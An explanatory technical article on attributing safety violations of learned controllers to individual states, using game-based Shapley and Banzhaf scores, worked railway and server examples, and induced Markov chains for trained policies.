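# Attributing safety violations of learned controllers to individual states and decisions

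## What is attributed, and the concepts needed

In the verification of computer systems, responsibility attribution means giving each part of a system a number for how much it influenced whether the system met a formal requirement. Here, the parts are the states a system can be in, or the decisions a controller makes in those states. A learned controller is a rule, often a neural network, that is produced by training rather than explicitly programmed. Responsibility is a technical term in this literature. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues exclude moral considerations from their notion of it in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, and their examples assign responsibility to railway switches and positions in a board game, among other things.

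The subject grew out of model checking, a family of algorithms that check whether every possible behaviour of a formal model of a system meets a requirement. The requirement, or specification, is a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". If some behaviour breaks the specification, the model checker returns that behaviour as evidence. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, distinguish knowing that a system fails from understanding why, and hold that model checking usually shows only that it fails.

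### A misrouted train

A small railway network from the paper on general power indices shows the gap. A train enters at switch s1, which sends it to switch s2 or s3. Switches s2 and s3 each send it either to its destination (✓) or onto an unfinished line (✗), where an accident happens.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| s1 | s2, s3 |
| s2 | ✓, ✗ |
| s3 | ✓, ✗ |
| ✓ | ✓ (the train stays) |
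| ✗ | ✗ (the train stays) |

Suppose a learned controller sets the switches, and an engineer uses a model checker to check whether the train can ever end up on the unfinished line. It can, and the model checker returns the sequence s1, s2, ✗.

This sequence records where the train went but not where else it could have gone. At s2, the other setting would have brought the train to its destination, so a correction there would have been enough. At s1, the other setting would have sent the train to s3, which the failing run never visits, and the outcome would have depended on the setting there.

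Blaming the last switch before the accident is unreliable, because a small change to the network can change which switch could have prevented it. If there were no track from s2 to the destination, the model checker could return the same three symbols, but there would be no choice at s2, and only a different setting at s1 could have helped. If instead both tracks out of s3 ran onto the unfinished line, the sequence would again be the same, but only a different setting at s2 could have helped. Telling these cases apart requires information from the model that the run does not contain.

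With three switches, a person can check the alternatives by eye, but this is harder for realistic failing runs. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that such runs can be very long despite various techniques for producing short ones, and a long run may pass through many states where no available choice would have changed the outcome.

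### States, actions, policies and runs

A *state* describes everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. In the railway model, it is only the train's position; in a model of a robot, it might include the robot's coordinates, speed and battery level. A *transition system* consists of a finite set of states S, a relation → that lists which states can directly follow each state, and an initial state. The table above is a complete transition system with five states and initial state s1.

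An *action* is one of the options available in a state, such as "send the train to s3" at s1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a *decision* is the action it picks in one state. The railway network has three switches with two settings each, so there are eight policies, four of which cause the accident. Two of those four send the train from s1 to s2 and from s2 to ✗, which is the run that the model checker returned. They differ only at s3, which the train never reaches, so a failing run does not determine which policy produced it.

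Policies of this kind depend only on the current state. Each state therefore has exactly one decision, and scoring states is equivalent to scoring decisions. A controller with memory of earlier events also fits this scheme if the modeller includes the contents of its memory in the state.

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an action leads to a probability distribution over next states. Suppose the mechanism at s1 sometimes sticks, so that the action "send the train to s3" works with probability 0.9 and otherwise lets the train roll on to s2. A policy that chooses this action at s1, the destination at s3 and the unfinished line at s2 causes an accident with probability 0.1. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance can change the outcome, and the specification holds with a definite probability. In a transition system without chance, fixing the actions leaves a single run,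 which either satisfies or violates the specification.

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states that begins in the initial state and follows the transitions. Short episodes fit this definition because final states repeat forever, so the failed journey is s1, s2, ✗, ✗, ✗ and so on. A *counterexample* is a run that violates the specification. If the violation is entering a bad state, the part of the run up to the first bad state is enough to show it, and the paper on general power indices defines counterexamples as such finite parts, with no state occurring twice. Baier, Klatt and colleagues also treat specifications whose violation no finite part of a run can show. For these they use lasso-shaped runs, which have a finite stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. They require that no state occurs twice in the stem and one pass through the loop, so that a rule that looks only at the current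 state can reproduce the run.

### Specifications

Four kinds of specification recur in this field. In the formulas below, F is a set of states, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not".

- *Safety*, □¬F: the run never enters F. For the railway, F contains only ✗, and the train must never reach the unfinished line.
- *Reachability*, ◇F: the run enters F at least once. The train must arrive at ✓ at some point.
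- *Büchi*, □◇F: the run visits F infinitely often. A shuttle train that circulates forever must keep returning to the depot for inspection, however long the gaps.
- *Parity*: every state carries a whole number, and the largest number that the run visits infinitely often must be even.

In the railway network, safety and reachability coincide because every train ends at ✓ or at ✗ within two steps. They would differ on a network with a siding where a train could circle forever, because that train would never have an accident but would also never arrive.

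Temporal logic can also combine these patterns. *Responsibility and verification* (Mascle, Baier and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that keeps testing a server and must run infinitely many tests but give only finitely many incorrect answers. The first requirement is a Büchi condition, and the second is the negation of one, since it forbids the failure state from recurring infinitely often. No finite log can refute either requirement. For example, a system that has given a thousand wrong answers might still give only correct ones from then on.

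### Games on graphs

Asking whether a set of states could have prevented a failure requires a definition of "could", because the outcome also depends on choices made in other states. The standard definition uses a game between two players on the graph of the transition system. The players are called Sat and Unsat, or sometimes Safe and Reach in papers that deal only with safety. Each state belongs to one player, who picks the next state from those the transitions allow whenever the play reaches that state. The play goes on forever and produces a run. Sat wins if the run satisfies the specification; otherwise Unsat wins.

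A *strategy* fixes a player's choice in every state they control. It is winning if it leads to a win whatever the opponent does. For all four kinds of specification above, exactly one of the players has a winning strategy from any given state, and that player needs only a strategy that depends on the current state alone. Such a strategy for Sat therefore has the same form as a policy, restricted to the states she controls. *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) traces these games to the study of automata and logic, from which they spread to program verification and synthesis, the automatic construction of systems from specifications.

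A safety game has a particularly simple solution, which works backwards from the bad states. The algorithm builds up the set of states from which Unsat can force the play into F:

1. Start with the set F itself.
2. Add every state of Unsat that has at least one successor in the set, since he can step into it.
3. Add every state of Sat whose successors all lie in the set, since she has no way out.
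4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The set can only grow, and the model is finite, so the procedure stops. Sat wins from every state outside the set. Each of her own states outside has at least one successor that is also outside, and her winning strategy is to move to such a successor. All successors of Unsat's states outside the set are also outside, because otherwise step 2 would have added the state. The play therefore never enters the set. With sensible bookkeeping, the running time is linear in the number of transitions.

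Suppose Sat controls s1 and s2 in the railway, and Unsat controls s3. The set starts as {✗}. State s3 joins it because Unsat can send the train from there to ✗. State s2 stays out because Sat can choose ✓, and s1 stays out because Sat can go to s2. Sat therefore wins by routing the train through s2. If Unsat controls s2 as well, both s2 and s3 join the set in the first round. State s1 joins in the second round because both its successors are already in the set, so Sat loses even though she moves first.

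When the model includes chance, the question becomes how high a probability of success Sat can guarantee, rather than whether she can win. The survey by Baier and colleagues reports that such games have a well-defined value, meaning that the highest probability Sat can guarantee equals the lowest to which Unsat can limit her. In the sticking-switch example above, suppose Sat controls s1 and s3 and Unsat controls s2. Sat tries to send the train to s3, and with probability 0.9 it gets there and goes on to the destination. With probability 0.1 it rolls to s2, where Unsat sends it to the accident. The value is 0.9, because Unsat would be certain to win if Sat aimed for s2 instead.

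### The Shapley value

Such games measure what a whole set of states can achieve. Ranking states requires a number for each one, and the usual method comes from cooperative game theory. A *cooperative game* consists of a finite set N of players and a *value function* v that assigns a number v(C) to every subset C of N, called a *coalition*. Economists read v(C) as the profit that the members of C can earn together. In verification, the players are states, or blocks of states that belong to the same component, and v(C) measures how well the coalition can secure the specification. Mascle and colleagues give Sat control of the states in C and Unsat control of all others, and set v(C) to 1 if Sat wins and 0 if Sat loses.

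These "players" are distinct from Sat and Unsat. For each coalition, one solves a game between Sat and Unsat. The results for all coalitions make up the cooperative game in which states receive their scores.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s as a way to divide a joint surplus, gives player s in a game with n players the score

Shap(s) = Σ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · [ v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C) ],

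where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain s. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of s to C: how much the coalition gains when s joins it.

The factorials count the orders in which players can join a coalition. The players join one at a time, in an order drawn at random from the n! possible ones. The members of C can join before s in |C|! orders, and the remaining n − |C| − 1 players can join after s in (n − |C| − 1)! orders. The fraction in the formula is therefore the probability that exactly the members of C have joined before s, and the Shapley value is the marginal contribution of s averaged over all joining orders.

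When v takes only the values 0 and 1 and adding players never lowers it, the coalition goes from failing to succeeding at most once in each joining order. A coalition C and a player s form a *switching pair* (also called a critical pair in some papers) if C fails and C together with s succeeds. The Shapley value of s is then the share of joining orders in which s makes the switch. Mascle and colleagues give an equivalent definition that reverses each order. Sat starts with all the states and gives them up one by one in random order, and the score of s is the probability that she first loses the ability to win when she gives up s.

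In a simple example, three people, a, b and c, vote on a motion that needs two votes to pass, so v(C) is 1 if C has at least two members and 0 otherwise. Player a forms a switching pair with {b} and with {c}, but not with the empty coalition, which would have only one vote after a joined, or with {b, c}, which already has two. Each switching pair has the weight 1! · 1! / 3! = 1/6, so a scores 1/3, and by symmetry so do b and c. Counting orders gives the same result, because the player who arrives second makes the switch, and each player arrives second in two of the six orders.

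If player a now has a veto, the motion needs a and at least one other player to pass. Player a changes the outcome from failing to passing by joining {b}, {c} or {b, c}. The first two cases have weight 1/6 each and the third has weight 2! · 0! / 3! = 1/3, so a's score is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. Player b changes the outcome only by joining {a}, so its score is 1/6, and c's score is the same.

In both votes the scores add up to 1. In every cooperative game, the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. This property is called *efficiency*. If players join in the order a, b, c, and so on, their marginal contributions are v(a) − v(∅), v(a, b) − v(a), v(a, b, c) − v(a, b), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel when these are added, leaving v(N) − v(∅). This total is the same for every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it. For a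 failed controller, the scores therefore sum to 1 if the failure occurs when the coalition is empty and the full coalition could have prevented it. If no coalition could have prevented it, every score is 0.

Efficiency is one of the axioms from which Shapley derived his formula. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists it with symmetry (relabelling the players relabels the scores in the same way) and linearity (the scores in a sum of two games are the sums of the scores in each). In that formulation, efficiency also requires that players who never change the value of any coalition receive 0. Other scores need not add up to the fixed total. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and in the plain majority vote it gives each player 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

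Because their total is fixed, Shapley values are easy to read as shares of a difference in v. They do not measure how likely a failure is, and the random order in which states are handed over does not describe how controllers are assembled. Baier and colleagues write in their survey that the exact number assigned by a notion of responsibility may have no meaning of its own, but that it can rank events by causal relevance.

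### What a fixed policy leaves open

Everything so far assumes that states have choices, but a trained policy has already made them all. If we build a transition system from the railway and the controller together and keep only the transitions that the controller actually takes, each state has a single successor. Sat and Unsat then have nothing to decide, whichever states each controls, so every coalition fails just as the empty one does. Every marginal contribution and every score is therefore 0, which is correct but doesn't help identify the states responsible for the violation.

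Getting informative scores requires allowing alternatives to choices that the policy has fixed. One must specify in which states to allow them and how actions are chosen in the other states. The literature contains several approaches.

Mascle and colleagues leave the decision in every state open and assume that states outside the coalition act against it. Their score is a *forward importance*, which depends only on the model and needs no failing run. *Backward responsibility* starts from one observed counterexample. The paper on general power indices "engraves" this run into the model, which means that states on the run must repeat their recorded actions unless they belong to the coalition. For states that the run never visited, the paper offers two conventions. The pessimistic one assumes that they act against the coalition unless they belong to it, and the optimistic one assumes that they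 all help it. A trained policy allows another option, because its action can be looked up in any state. In a *policy-following* value function, the coalition chooses the best actions and every other state keeps its trained decision.

On the railway, these stipulations give different answers even for a coalition with a single member. Consider whether s1 alone could have prevented the accident in the run s1, s2, ✗. It can send the train to s3, but the outcome then depends on s3. Under the optimistic convention, s3 routes the train to its destination, and s1 succeeds. Under the pessimistic convention, s3 routes it to the unfinished line, and s1 fails. If s3 keeps its trained decision, the answer depends on which of the two policies that produce this run the controller has learned, because the train arrives under one and the accident still happens under the other.

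## Scoring states with the Shapley value

Forward importance and backward responsibility use the same Shapley formula but different games between Sat and Unsat. Backward responsibility also depends on a failing run, so the scores of a model's states can differ from one failure to another. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) traces the distinction to van de Poel's philosophical work on responsibility and presents both procedures.

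### Forward importance

To calculate forward importance, Mascle and colleagues keep every transition of the model and let Unsat control all states outside the coalition. A coalition therefore succeeds only if Sat can guarantee the specification by controlling its states, whatever Unsat chooses in the others. With the full coalition, Sat controls every state and picks the run, so the coalition succeeds if at least one run satisfies the specification. With the empty coalition, Unsat picks the run, so the coalition succeeds only if all runs satisfy it. The scores therefore sum to 1 if some runs satisfy the specification and others violate it, and are all 0 otherwise.

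In the railway, no switch can prevent an accident on its own. If Sat controls only s1, the train goes on to s2 or s3, and Unsat controls both. If she controls only s2, Unsat uses s1 to send the train to s3 and from there to the unfinished line. Controlling only s3 fails in the same way. Any two switches are enough. If Sat controls s1 and one other switch, she can send the train to that other switch, and if she controls s2 and s3, she controls the switch on either route. This is the plain majority vote from the previous section, so each switch scores 1/3.

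The states ✓ and ✗ have only one successor each, so controlling them changes nothing and they score 0. Mascle and colleagues prove that leaving out players that score 0 does not change the other players' scores. The railway calculation therefore needs only three players, although the model has five states.

### The server example

The main example in Mascle and colleagues' paper is the server test from the previous section. In the state check, the system sends a request to a server, sv. A correct answer leads to the state ok and an incorrect one to the state fail. From fail, the system must send another request, but from ok it may send one or wait. The specification requires infinitely many tests and only finitely many incorrect answers.

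Sat wins this game exactly when she controls both sv and ok. Without sv, she cannot stop Unsat from answering incorrectly forever, and without ok, she cannot stop him from waiting forever. The states check and fail offer no choice. When states join the coalition in random order, whichever of sv and ok joins second makes it succeed, so each scores 1/2.

Suppose the system has a backup server, sv', and check chooses which of the two servers receives each request. Sat then needs ok and at least two of check, sv and sv'. If she controls both servers, every answer is correct wherever the requests go. If she controls check and one server, she sends every request to that server. If she controls only one of the three, she loses. For example, if she controls sv but not check or sv', Unsat sends every request to sv' and answers it incorrectly.

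Four states now have influence. With four players, a switching pair has weight 2! · 1! / 4! = 1/12 if the coalition has two members and 3! · 0! / 4! = 1/4 if it has three.

| State | Coalitions that it switches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ok | {check, sv}, {check, sv'}, {sv, sv'}, {check, sv, sv'} | 3 · 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| check | {ok, sv}, {ok, sv'} | 2 · 1/12 = 1/6 |
| sv | {ok, check}, {ok, sv'} | 2 · 1/12 = 1/6 |
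| sv' | {ok, check}, {ok, sv} | 2 · 1/12 = 1/6 |

The backup lowers the score of sv from 1/2 to 1/6 because the system can now work without sv. The score of check rises from 0 to 1/6 because there is now a choice to make in that state. The score of ok stays at 1/2 because a second server cannot replace the decision to keep testing. Mascle and colleagues point out that a measure based only on each state's smallest switching pair would give all four states 1/3.

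The high score of ok illustrates a general result in the same paper. If no coalition that contains s but lacks s' can succeed, then s' scores at least as high as s. Here, check and both servers depend on ok in this way. In the version with one server, sv and ok depend on each other, so their scores must be equal.

Mascle and colleagues suggest that if Sat can control only some of her states, she should choose those with high importance. Those states may not be enough to secure the specification. In the server example with a backup, ok and any one of the other three states have the highest total score of any pair, but no such pair can secure the specification. The scores rank individual states by their average contribution, so finding a sufficient set still requires solving the games for the candidate sets.

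### Components and negated specifications

The players can be groups of states as well as single states. In a railway, one operator may control several switches, and the operator's importance may be more useful to know than that of each switch. The definition then uses a partition of the states into blocks, and each block joins or leaves a coalition as a whole.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann give an example with seven switches outside a station where one of two platforms is closed for maintenance. Alice controls two switches, Bob two and Charlie three. Alice can route the train to the open platform on her own, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. The empty coalition, {Bob} and {Charlie} each become able to route the train there when Alice joins. These cases have weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so she scores 2/3. Bob makes this difference only when he joins {Charlie}, and Charlie only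 when he joins {Bob}, so each scores 1/6.

Their version of the definition also lets the modeller exclude states from the scoring. Sat always controls the *auxiliary* states, and Unsat always controls the *adversarial* ones. Adversarial states can represent an environment that makes its own moves and should not receive any responsibility.

Forward importance has another property that affects how one should read the numbers: replacing the specification with its negation leaves all scores unchanged. To see why, let w(C) be 1 if coalition C can force a violation. Exactly one player wins each game, so w(C) = 1 − v(N \ C), where N \ C contains the players outside C. When s joins C, the value of w therefore rises by

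v(N \ C) − v(N \ (C ∪ {s})).

This is the marginal contribution of s to the coalition N \ (C ∪ {s}) in the original game. That coalition has n − |C| − 1 members, and the Shapley formula gives coalitions of size k and n − k − 1 the same weight. Summing over all coalitions therefore gives the same score.

As a result, a score of 2/3 can mean two opposite things. Alice scores 2/3 because she can secure the specification alone. The player with a veto in the previous section also scored 2/3, but could achieve nothing alone, and the others could achieve nothing without that player. The two games are each other's negations in the sense just described. An engineer who wants to know whether a state is sufficient or indispensable has to look at the coalitions used to compute the score.

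### Branching-time specifications

All specifications so far describe single runs. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes the tree of all possible continuations. It can express, for example, that the train can still reach its destination from every position it might get into. Such a formula already covers all successors of a state, so Sat and Unsat have nothing to choose.

To restore a choice, Mascle and colleagues use *modal transition systems*, in which some transitions are mandatory and others optional. Each state chooses which of its optional transitions to keep. Once every state has chosen, the result is an ordinary transition system in which the CTL formula is either true or false.

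The players make these choices for the whole system at once. *Responsibility in verification* (Mascle, 2021) explains that if they built the tree turn by turn, neither player would have a winning strategy for some formulas, so v would not be defined. The order still matters, because a player who moves second can react to the first. In the *two-turn* version, Sat moves first, and a coalition succeeds if the formula holds for every response. In the *concurrent* version, both players choose simultaneously and may randomise, and v(C) is the highest probability of success that Sat can guarantee. The same coalitions have value 1 in both versions. A coalition that fails in the two-turn version can still have a positive value in the concurrent one, so some states score 0 only in the two-turn version.

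### Engraving a failed run

Forward importance can't distinguish s2 from s3 in the railway, because the network is symmetric. After an accident on the route s1, s2, ✗, however, the engineer knows that the train passed s2 and that s2 sent it onto the unfinished line. Baier and colleagues, in the paper on general power indices, argue that s2 should then receive more responsibility than s3. Their *engraving* construction builds the observed run into the game. For a coalition C, it works as follows:

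1. Go through the states on the failing run. If a state is not in C, delete all its outgoing transitions except the one that the run took.
2. Leave the transitions of all other states as they are. These are the members of C and the states that the run never visited.
3. Give Sat control of the members of C.
4. Give the unvisited states outside C to Unsat for the *pessimistic* version, or to Sat for the *optimistic* version.
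5. Solve the game, and set v(C) to 1 if Sat wins and to 0 if she loses.

The visited states outside C have only one transition left, the one taken in the failing run, so it makes no difference who controls them. A policy that depends only on the current state would make the same choice if the train arrived there again.

For C = {s1} in the railway, the construction deletes the track from s2 to the destination and leaves everything else in place:

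| State | Next states in the original model | Next states for C = {s1} |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | s2, s3 | s2, s3 |
| s2 | ✓, ✗ | ✗ |
| s3 | ✓, ✗ | ✓, ✗ |

Sat therefore has to send the train to s3. As in the previous section, {s1} fails in the pessimistic version and succeeds in the optimistic one.

The next table shows the result for every coalition, with the forward version for comparison.

| Coalition | Forward | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
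|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {s1} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {s2} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {s3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {s1, s2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {s1, s3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {s2, s3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pessimistic version differs from the forward version only for {s2}. In the forward game, Unsat can bypass s2 by sending the train to s3. After engraving, s1 has to send the train to s2 as it did before, so s2 alone can prevent the accident. The optimistic version differs from the pessimistic one only for {s1}, which now succeeds because s3 helps.

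Values never decrease from left to right in this table, and the same is true for other models. Engraving removes options only from states outside the coalition, which can't hurt Sat, and the optimistic convention then gives her more states. The forward and pessimistic versions both treat unvisited states as opponents, and Baier and colleagues describe the two as closely related. An optimistic forward version would be pointless because, with no run to engrave, Sat would control every state whatever the coalition, so no state could make a difference.

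### Scores after the accident

With three players, a switching pair has weight 1/3 if its coalition is empty or has two members, and 1/6 if it has one. The following table lists all switching pairs. For each switch, it gives the coalitions that start to succeed when that switch joins.

| Version | s1 switches | s2 switches | s3 switches | Scores of s1, s2, s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | {s2}, {s3} | {s1}, {s3} | {s1}, {s2} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
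| Pessimistic | {s3} | ∅, {s1}, {s3} | {s1} | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Optimistic | ∅, {s3} | ∅, {s3} | none | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In the pessimistic version, s2 scores 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. It can avert the accident alone, so it makes the switch unless s1 and s3 have both joined before it. States s1 and s3 can avert the accident only together, so each has one switching pair and scores 1/6. In the optimistic version, s1 and s2 can each avert the accident alone, and each scores 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. State s3 scores 0 because it helps avert the accident whether or not it is controlled.

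Every coalition that succeeds in the pessimistic version also succeeds in the optimistic version, but a state's score can still be lower in the optimistic version. For example, the score of s2 falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because the scores still sum to 1 and s1's score rises.

Negating the specification can change backward responsibility, but not forward importance. For example, the run s1, s2, ✗ violates "the train never reaches the unfinished line" but satisfies the negation, "the train eventually reaches the unfinished line", so it can't serve as the failing run for the negated specification.

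### Banzhaf values and other power indices

Baier and colleagues define responsibility for a whole family of scores that they call *general power indices*, and which the game-theoretic literature also calls semivalues. A general power index has the form

R(s) = Σ p_|C| · [ v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions C without s. The weights p₀, …, pₙ₋₁ depend only on the size of the coalition. There are (n − 1 choose k) coalitions of size k that don't contain s, and the definition requires

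Σ (n − 1 choose k) · p_k = 1, with k running from 0 to n − 1.

A state's score is therefore a weighted average of its marginal contributions. The Shapley value uses the factorial fractions from the previous section as weights, which gives each coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value sets every p_k to 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives each individual coalition the same weight. This favours medium-sized coalitions because there are more of them.

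For the three switches, every coalition has the Banzhaf weight 1/4, so the score is the number of switching pairs divided by four. In the pessimistic version, s1, s2 and s3 have one, three and one switching pairs, so their Banzhaf values are 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. The forward values add up to 3/2, as in the majority vote. The optimistic values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which happen to add up to 1.

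The Banzhaf value of s2 is the probability that adding s2 makes the difference when a fair coin toss decides whether each other switch is in the coalition. The calculation for s1 uses coin tosses for s2 and s3 instead. The condition on the weights ensures that each player's weights add up to 1, but the scores of different players need not add up to a fixed total. Shapley values do, because they average over joining orders, and exactly one switch makes the difference in each order.

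Banzhaf values are therefore unsuitable as shares of responsibility, but they can still rank states, and here they give the same order as the Shapley values. Extreme weights show how much the choice of index can matter. If p₀ = 1 and all other weights are 0, a state scores 1 if it can avert the failure alone and 0 otherwise, so the pessimistic scores of the switches are 0, 1 and 0. If pₙ₋₁ = 1 instead, a state scores 1 only if all the other states together could not avert the failure without it. No switch meets this condition, so all three score 0. Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value in their experiments, on the grounds that it is the most widely used general power index.

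### Why optimistic scores are all or nothing

In the optimistic version, s1 and s2 have equal scores even though s2 can lead the train directly to the destination and s1 needs another switch to do so. More generally, Baier and colleagues prove that, for safety specifications, all states with a positive optimistic score have the same score, and that these are exactly the states that could each have averted the failure on its own.

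The central step is to show that every successful coalition has at least one member that succeeds alone. In the optimistic game, Unsat has no choices left, so a successful coalition produces a single safe run. Let s be the state furthest along the failing run that this safe run visits. Then s must belong to the coalition, because otherwise engraving would have forced the safe run on to the next state of the failing run. Let s be the only member of the coalition. Engraving leads the new run along the failing run to s, where it leaves by the same path as the safe run. If this path never returns to the failing run, the system stays safe. If it does return, it arrives at s or an earlier state, and the new run follows the failing run back to s and leaves by the same path again. It can repeat this loop forever without entering a bad state.

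Let W be the set of states that can succeed alone. A coalition succeeds if and only if it contains at least one member of W. In a random joining order, the first member of W to arrive turns the coalition from failing to succeeding, and each member is equally likely to be first. Every state in W therefore has a Shapley score of 1/|W|, and all other states score 0. The Banzhaf score of each state in W is 1/2^(|W|−1), the probability that fair coin tosses leave out all the other members of W. All states in W lie on the failing run, because control of an unvisited state changes nothing in the optimistic game.

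Baier, Klatt and colleagues extend the result to reachability. A run needs to reach its target only once, so the last state at which a successful run leaves the failing one can succeed alone. For Büchi specifications, which require visits to a target to recur forever, the result no longer holds. Consider a shuttle that has to keep returning to a depot:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| a | b, depot |
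| b | a, siding |
| siding | siding, depot |
| depot | b |

Suppose the shuttle travels from a to b and then stays in the siding forever. If only the decision at a can change, the shuttle can visit the depot once, but it then continues to b and ends up in the siding. If only the decision at b can change, the shuttle can circulate between a and b, but it never visits the depot. Changing both decisions can keep the shuttle on the loop a, depot, b, which satisfies the specification. Changing only the decision at the siding can also satisfy it, by sending the shuttle to the depot every time and creating the loop b, siding, depot.

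A coalition therefore succeeds if it contains the siding or both a and b. The optimistic scores are 2/3 for the siding and 1/6 each for a and b, so they are no longer all or nothing. The argument for safety fails here because it relies on repeating a loop. If the shuttle only had to stay out of the siding, b could succeed alone by sending it back to a each time. That loop avoids the siding forever but never visits the depot, and b can't change this because a repeats its recorded decision. Baier, Klatt and colleagues give a similar example in which one state matters only in combination with an earlier one.

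### Blaming a switch that the train never reached

The pessimistic version gives s3 a score of 1/6, although the train never went there and nothing in the run suggests that s3 was set incorrectly. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that s1 and s3 naturally share responsibility because s1 can avoid the accident only if s3 helps.

This defence is convincing if responsibility means power over the outcome, as the paper defines it, but weaker if one reads the score as evidence of a fault. A score of 1/6 for s3 means that controlling s3 would sometimes have been useful. The score would be the same if the trained controller had set s3 correctly all along. An engineer who searches a pessimistic ranking for bad decisions may therefore find states where the policy already does the right thing.

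The pessimistic version does not assign blame to every switch a train might have passed. In a larger example, Baier and colleagues model Dresden Central Station and analyse a train that arrived at the wrong platform. Switch 35 could have corrected the route on its own and scores 3/4. Switches 36, 37 and 42 could have corrected it only together, and they score 1/12 each. Switches 34, 39, 40 and 41 lie on another route to the correct platform, but they all score 0 because that route also passes switch 35, which could have corrected the train's route without them.

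The pessimistic scores also depend on how many alternatives the model contains. Baier and colleagues replace s3 with five switches, t1 to t5, each of which can send the train to the destination or to the unfinished line. The observed accident is the same, but the score of s1 rises from 1/6 to about 0.357 and that of s2 falls from 2/3 to about 0.524. Each new switch scores about 0.024. Switch s1 is more powerful because it now needs to be combined with only one of the five new switches.

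With m such switches, s1 scores m / (2(m + 2)) and each of the new switches scores 1 / ((m + 1)(m + 2)). As m grows, the scores of s1 and s2 both approach 1/2, their optimistic scores, and the total score of the unvisited switches approaches 0. When m is large, at least one of the new switches has very likely joined the coalition before s1, so assuming that all the others are hostile has little effect. If the five switches form a single block, the scores return to 1/6 for s1, 2/3 for s2 and 1/6 for the block. So a modeller can change the scores of the states on the run by dividing the same unvisited part of the system more finely.

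### Crediting a switch with help that nobody observed

The optimistic version has the opposite problem. It gives s1 the same score as s2 on the assumption that s3 would have sent the train to its destination, an outcome nobody observed. If s3 was set to the unfinished line, changing s1 would only have moved the accident elsewhere.

Baier and colleagues defend the optimistic version as a simple test for whether a state could have changed the outcome by itself, and recommend it when a yes-or-no answer is enough. It is also much easier to compute than the pessimistic version. They illustrate it with Peg Solitaire, a one-player board game in which the player removes pegs by jumping a neighbouring peg over them into an empty hole, aiming to leave only one. In the game they analyse, the player gets stuck after twelve moves. The last position with a positive optimistic score is the one before the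 eighth move, from which a different sequence of six moves would have won. After the eighth move, every position scores 0 because the game is already lost.

The optimistic assumption is reasonable in this game because the same player makes all the moves. A player who had made a better eighth move could plausibly also have made the right moves in the unfamiliar positions that followed. In the railway, the corresponding assumption is that someone who corrects s1 can also set s3 correctly. That assumption needs separate support if a different operator controls s3, or if the engineer intends to change only one decision of a trained controller.

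Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann work with the pessimistic version, which they consider more interesting because the optimistic one reduces to a yes-or-no notion for safety. Their auxiliary and adversarial states also let the modeller separate two assumptions that the pessimistic version combines: that unvisited states outside the coalition are hostile, and that unvisited states can receive scores. If the modeller declares s3 adversarial, it is always hostile and never receives a score. Then s1 can't avert the accident in any coalition without s2, so s2 scores 1 and s1 scores 0. If the modeller declares s3 auxiliary, it always helps, and s1 and s2 each score 1/2, as in the optimistic version.

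The choice of version depends on what the engineer wants to know. Before any failure, the engineer can use forward importance to find the switches whose control matters most for keeping trains safe in general. After a failure, the optimistic version identifies the points on the run where a different decision could have been enough to prevent it, provided everything off the run went well afterwards. The pessimistic version measures how much control each state had over the outcome when a coalition can rely only on its own members and on the recorded decisions.

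Neither backward version uses the decision that a trained controller would have made at s3, so the two policies that produce the run s1, s2, ✗ get the same scores.

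## Setting up the calculation for a trained policy

To tell those two policies apart, an engineer also needs to know what the controller would do at s3. If the controller is a neural network, the engineer can feed in the features of s3 and read off the action. Repeating this query over many states and combining the actions with a model of the environment gives something a probabilistic model checker can analyse.

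*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification for policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Step-wise methods check whether a network can pick an unsafe action for some input in a given region, and ignore what happens afterwards. Multi-step methods analyse the policy and its environment together over time. Attribution needs the multi-step view because sending a train from s1 to s2 is not unsafe in itself and matters only because of what may happen at s2.

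### Building the induced Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a Markov decision process without choices, so each state has a single probability distribution over next states. Fixing a policy in an MDP yields the *induced Markov chain*. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that builds this chain by letting the model checker Storm call the trained policy while it constructs the model. The procedure is as follows:

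1. Start from the initial state.
2. Feed the features of the current state to the network and read off its action.
3. Look up this action in the environment model, and add the possible next states with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state, except where the specification is already decided.
5. Compute the probability of a violation in the finished chain.

The last step solves a system of linear equations. Let x(s) be the probability of an eventual violation from state s. It is 1 if s is a bad state and 0 if the chain can't reach a bad state from s. In every other state, x(s) is the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

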